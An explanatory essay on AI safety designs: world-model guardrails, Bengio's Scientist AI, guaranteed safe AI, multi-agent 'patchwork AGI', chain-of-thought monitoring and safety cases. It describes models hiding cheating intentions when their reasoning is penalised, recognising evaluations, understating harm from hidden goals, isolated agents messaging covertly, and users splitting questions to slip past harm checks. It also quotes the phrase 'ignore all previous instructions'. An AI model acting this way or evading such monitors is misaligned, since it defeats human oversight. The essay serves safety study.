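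Some replies propose changes to the design, such as giving the cost module the world model's representation of a scene instead of the raw video, so that a doctored film of smiling people would not fool it. But the world model continues to learn, and its internal numbers may change their meaning while the cost module stays fixed. The guardrail could then misread them, much as a decision module misreads signals from another system's perception module. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests further changes to address Byrnes's objections. It also argues that the design is worth studying even for readers who don't expect it to work, because researchers need practice at finding faults in plans for safe AI, including plans that AI systems write. LeCun's guardrails provide a place to put good goals, but the exchange has not yet produced a method for specifying them.

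### When the world model is wrong

Even a perfectly specified guardrail can fail, because the planner applies it to predicted states. For example, the robot on a line has to get from position 0 to position 3 without standing on the wet floor at position 2. It plans to move +1 and then +2. The world model predicts that the first move will end at position 1, which is permitted, but the robot skids and stops at position 2, on the wet floor.

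The guardrail scored the prediction correctly. Raising its penalty from 10 to 1,000, or banning position 2 outright, would not change the plan, because the world model predicts that the robot never touches position 2. The guardrail's penalty matters only once the model allows for the skid. Suppose the robot can also stay at position 0, where it is penalized 3 per step for its distance from the goal, or 6 over two steps. If it skids, it can still reach position 3 on its second move.

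| Chance of a skid in the world model | Penalty for position 2 | Expected cost of moving | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 | 6 | Move |
| 0% | 30 | 2 | 6 | Move |
| 20% | 10 | 3.8 | 6 | Move |
| 20% | 30 | 7.8 | 6 | Wait |

In the last row, moving has an 80% chance of a cost of 2 and a 20% chance of a cost of 31, which averages 7.8. The JEPA robots built so far predict a single future for each series of actions, so the first two rows apply to them.

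High average accuracy doesn't solve this either. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans and the world model is right about 990 of them. The other ten are dangerous, but the model predicts that they are safe and more efficient than the rest. The model is 99% accurate, yet the planner picks a dangerous plan every time. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to establish safety. Yu follows errors through six stages, from observations to the updates a system makes after acting, and notes that an error can persist through those updates. For instance, a robot that records its skid as a normal move of +1 will plan the same move again.

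### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, wants to leave goals out of the central component. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The safety argument is that dangerous agency needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as matters of degree and proposes a system with a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

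*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component more precisely, as a Predictor that receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. An LLM predicts text, so if most documents about a pump repeat the manufacturer's claim that it is safe, the LLM learns to repeat the claim. The Predictor's training data would record only that the manufacturer made the claim on a certain date, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the pump is safe. Only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven statements enter the data as facts.

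This format might also help against prompt injection. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, explains in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero expects familiar attacks of this kind to become much less effective, but says this needs more study.

The training also has to be "consequence-invariant". The Predictor's score may depend on how well it explains a fixed set of data, but never on what happens after someone uses its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for accuracy after release could likewise learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict, but training on fixed data doesn't reward this.

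A prediction can affect events even if the system making it has no goal. An election forecast can change how people vote, so there may be more than one forecast that would come true if the system published it. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This removes the feedback, but the answer then describes a slightly different world from the one where people read it.

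### Checking the Predictor's own answers

An accurate answer can still be dangerous, so software around the Predictor asks it how likely harm would be if the answer were released, and how likely if it were not. If these probabilities are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub>, the difference that matters is

ln(*p*<sub>1</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) − ln(*p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>))

and above a fixed threshold the software withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7. If it were already 29%, the difference would be only 0.05, because the answer would hardly change the danger.

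A patient user might get around a check that evaluates each answer separately. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the user asks ten questions, each of which adds 0.3. The software releases every answer, but together they add 3, which raises a 1% chance of harm to about 17%. To prevent this, the software would have to keep a running total for each user and detect when one person uses several accounts. The Predictor itself cannot keep the total, because the 2025 design deliberately gives it no memory between questions.

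The formal result in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor with a hidden goal. Such a Predictor would have to understate harm on many questions in a coordinated way to get past the check. Under the paper's assumptions, Predictors that do this are very rare among those that training could produce, and nothing in the training favours them, so the probability of getting one is small.

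A simplified calculation shows how much depends on those assumptions. If a harmful plan required 20 separate understatements, each with an independent 10% chance of arising by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 10<sup>−20</sup>. But a single internal goal could produce all 20 at once, and the risk would then depend on how likely that goal is to arise. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives one reason to expect that likelihood to be low. In its system, each extra bit in a theory's description halves the theory's starting probability, so a hidden agenda that takes 10 extra bits to describe makes that probability 1,024 times lower. This is plausible for elaborate agendas, but nobody has measured how many bits a dangerous goal would take in a real network.

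The Predictor also might not reveal what it has learned. A system may represent a fact internally and still give the answer a person would give. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to the summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the design doesn't fully solve it. The Predictor may not report everything it has learned, but he argues that people can trust it when it expresses high confidence.

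LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the theorem part of a formal safety case. The theorem is useful, but it covers only one component of a system that nobody has built. The paper gives requirements for converting ordinary text into the special training format but no finished algorithm, and it does not cover unintentional mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also judges harm by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the data, so an honest Predictor can still miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

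The separation from action can also disappear after training. If a program queries the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, and includes the result in the next query, the combination is an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers, and in their design any agency belongs in ordinary code that people can audit. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how this might work when an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer allows the installation only if the risks are below set limits. That layer is part of the harness, so a buyer who replaces the harness can remove the protection without changing the Predictor.

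### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also want to check actions against a prediction, but they ask for something closer to a proof. Bengio is one of the paper's 17 authors. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
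- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The approach's main advantage is that the AI system being checked can have any architecture, even a network that nobody understands. Its assumptions about structure instead concern the three parts around the system and the requirement that nothing reaches the world without verification.

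Suppose the cup-fetching robot must never be moving when it touches a person. A person's path is hard to predict, so the world model might allow any path at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot travels at 1 metre per second and takes one second to stop, the two can close a gap of at most 3 metres while it brakes. A robot that always starts to brake at 3 metres or more therefore meets the specification, whichever way the person walks. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of model for human behaviour because a verifier can check a set of possibilities without anyone predicting which will happen. However, the robot will stop for many people who were never going to walk into it, and the proof doesn't cover someone who runs at 4 metres per second or whom the sensors miss.

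A guarantee is therefore only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe according to the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

over *n* steps. With an *ε* of one in 10,000, that is 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000. A robot that takes one step per second reaches the second figure in under three hours.

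Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where none is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. A level 1 model is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, and V-JEPA 2-AC would probably belong there. At level 3, experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, the model is a verified simplification of the laws of physics. Engineers already write good models by hand for aircraft controllers, but hardly anyone thinks they could do the same for an economy.

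Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for a model of this quality. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. An AI system that could carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity would need an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible. And every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

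The third reply is right, but some methods require more assumptions than others. Disconnecting a computer from the internet requires fewer assumptions about the world than predicting everything the computer might do online. The second reply has a gap, because a verifier needs an accurate model of every route to an attacker's goal, while the attacker needs an accurate model of only one. An AI system might also cause great harm by mistake, which requires no accurate model.

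Specifications are also hard to write. Rules against collisions are routine in robotics, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful advice" that would work for a general chatbot. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limited substitutes that are easier to define, but these suit a narrow system much better than an AGI.

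Some researchers hope that agents will learn models that a verifier can use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it at the same time, with a measured error between the two. The formula for *ε* could use this error as an input. But the paper presents this as a vision, and the measured error may not hold after the environment changes.

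### AGI as a collection of systems

Most safety methods are designed for a single system, whether they train it, inspect it or check its actions. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI was more likely to consist of many separate services. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, one service might translate, another design a part, and another test the design. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new AI, although none would need broad goals of its own.

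Drexler's model is reassuring if the boundaries hold. A service with a fixed task, a budget and a deadline has little need for long-term plans, and people can compare the output of several services that do the same job. But the boundaries have drawbacks, since a network trained end to end may outperform a chain of services, and customers may prefer an assistant that remembers them and works unsupervised. Engineers can also connect a planning service, a memory and a service that carries out plans, which together form an agent that no single supplier designed.

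In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if general intelligence arises from connections between AI agents, perhaps without anyone intending it. In a "patchwork AGI", no single agent is generally intelligent, but a network of them is. For example, to produce a financial report, agent A divides up the work, B finds news and company filings, C extracts the figures, D runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to favour such networks, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks.

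A developer's tests might miss a patchwork AGI because each agent in it would score below the threshold for AGI. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring what the most capable groups of agents can do, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. People might also be part of the patchwork if the agents set the objectives and hire human experts for narrow tasks.

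### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Suppose a company gives three purchasing agents a shared budget of $100 and allows each to spend at most $40. Engineers test each agent thousands of times, and none exceeds its limit. Then each agent makes a $40 purchase, and together they spend $120, which is $20 over budget even though each stayed within its limit. More testing of the individual agents would not have revealed the problem, because the budget applies to their combined spending, which none of them controls.

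The company could lower each limit to $33, so the total could never exceed $99. The agents would not need to communicate, but none of them could buy a $40 item, even on a day when the other two spent nothing. Alternatively, the agents could check a shared record before they buy. That fails if all three read the record at the same moment, find that nobody has spent anything, and go ahead. To prevent this, the record has to reserve the money for one agent before the next can read it. So the safety of the group depends on a component outside the agents, and on all of them using it.

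Limits on individual agents cap the total only if the number of agents is known. If an agent can create helpers with limits of their own, the total has no ceiling. Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent, including those created by other agents, have an identity that nobody can forge, linked to a legal owner. A company could then set one limit for all of an owner's agents.

This is one of many controls in their plan, which treats the agents as participants in a market. Agents would deposit money that they lose if they misbehave, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suddenly, and an agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee for the trouble this caused the others. The market would be insulated from the internet and the real financial system, with controlled points of entry and exit. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025)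 calls such a market a sandbox economy, and classifies sandboxes by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how easily things pass through their boundaries. A network of agents that emerged without being designed would have a very porous boundary.

Insulation is also hard to maintain. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

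Tomašev and colleagues argue that a patchwork AGI might be easier to govern than a single one, because regulators could watch transactions between agents instead of trying to interpret the inside of a network. This is an advantage if the agents can cooperate only through recorded channels. The advantage would be much smaller if many of the agents were copies of one model, since copies may respond to the same situation in the same way without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues mention copies as a possible benefit because they may be less likely to work against one another, but copies would also share the same faults. If AGI turned out to be one large model, market controls would still limit what it could buy and whom it could contact, but not its internal reasoning.

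### Reasoning that people can read

Models trained to reason usually write out their working, which safety researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. If the browsing agent's reasoning includes a plan to send company files to an address from a supplier's web page, a monitor can stop the request before the harness runs it. A monitor that sees only the request might mistake it for ordinary work.

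In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including contributors from several leading AI companies, argued for monitoring a model's chain of thought. Part of their argument is based on the structure of the transformer. Information passes up through a fixed number of layers for each token, and a result at the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long calculation therefore has to go through the text. A model may not need to write anything for easier tasks, but it may still tend to reason in the open because it learned from human explanations.

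The paper's subtitle calls this opportunity "fragile". It depends on the model doing the important reasoning in text, the text meaning what it appears to mean, and the reasoning affecting the action. An architecture that passed lists of numbers back to its own lower layers could reason at length without producing any text. Training can also make the text misleading. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating led it to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. If a developer uses the monitor's verdicts as a training signal, the model may learn to write text that merely passes the monitor.

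Even current transformers do some reasoning without writing it down. When Claude worked out how many legs a spider has, the word "spider" appeared only in its internal numbers. One hidden step is harmless, but larger models might be able to do more steps this way. GPT-6 Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness with its reasoning switched off, though it could still carry information between moves. Good results therefore don't always require a long private chain of thought.

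In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed scoring the quality of monitoring by multiplying the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of good cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 95% of the good ones scores 0.855. If the reasoning becomes less informative and the monitor catches only 60% of the bad cases, the score falls to 0.57.

A monitor can score well and still leave people with many false alarms to review. Suppose the better of these monitors checks a million actions by an agent, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 900 of the harmful actions but also flags 49,950 harmless ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false. A second monitor could check the alarms, but two LLMs that read the same misleading text may make the same mistake.

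In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. The right response depends on why it fell. If Astra writes less because it needs fewer steps, asking for longer explanations may produce text that has little to do with how it reached its answer. If training has changed the style of its reasoning, a different training method might restore monitorability. In either case, a safety argument that relied on an earlier model's readable reasoning may not hold for the next one. Access also matters, because a company that builds on another developer's model may receive its private reasoning in a form that only that developer can read.

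### Safety cases and capability thresholds

Some methods assume much less about what is inside the system. A safety case, which engineers have long used for nuclear plants and railways, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments an AI developer could make. One is that the system cannot cause a catastrophe even if it tries, and another is that the safeguards around it would stop such an attempt. A developer can test both claims without deciding whether the system has a world model, a separate store of goals or readable thoughts.

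To set capability thresholds, a developer decides in advance which abilities would call for stronger precautions, then tests for them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one example, the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023. A level 2 system shows early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet of much practical use. A level 3 system substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or can do some things autonomously. The levels apply to any design because they classify systems by what they can do.

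These methods still assume that the tests reveal what the system can do, which depends partly on its architecture. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra did badly on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and almost perfectly in another. If a developer had set a 50% threshold on a test of some dangerous ability and seen a similar gap, the same model would have passed or failed depending on the software around it. A claim that a system cannot do something therefore has to hold for the best harness that anyone will build for it. If the model's weights are public, someone may build that harness years after the test.

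Testers also assume that the system behaves the same way in use as it does in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can rule out a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them, and the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites evidence that models are getting better at recognising when they are being evaluated. An argument based on safeguards is less exposed to this problem, because the developer can have experts act as a hostile model and try to defeat the safeguards. But the argument depends on the experts being at least as inventive as the model.

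Even when a system isn't deceiving its testers, a test without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles under the same conditions. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of completing that test without one. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. If a disaster must not happen even once, no practical amount of ordinary use would be enough to rule it out. The developer then has to argue from how the system works, which requires some knowledge of its parts.

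A safety analysis must also define what counts as the system. Thresholds for dangerous abilities usually apply to one developer's model, tested with tools that the developer chose. In a patchwork AGI, the dangerous ability would belong to a combination of models from several companies, so each company could truthfully report that its own model was below the threshold. The customer who connected the models would be the first to have the whole system, and might never have agreed to test it.
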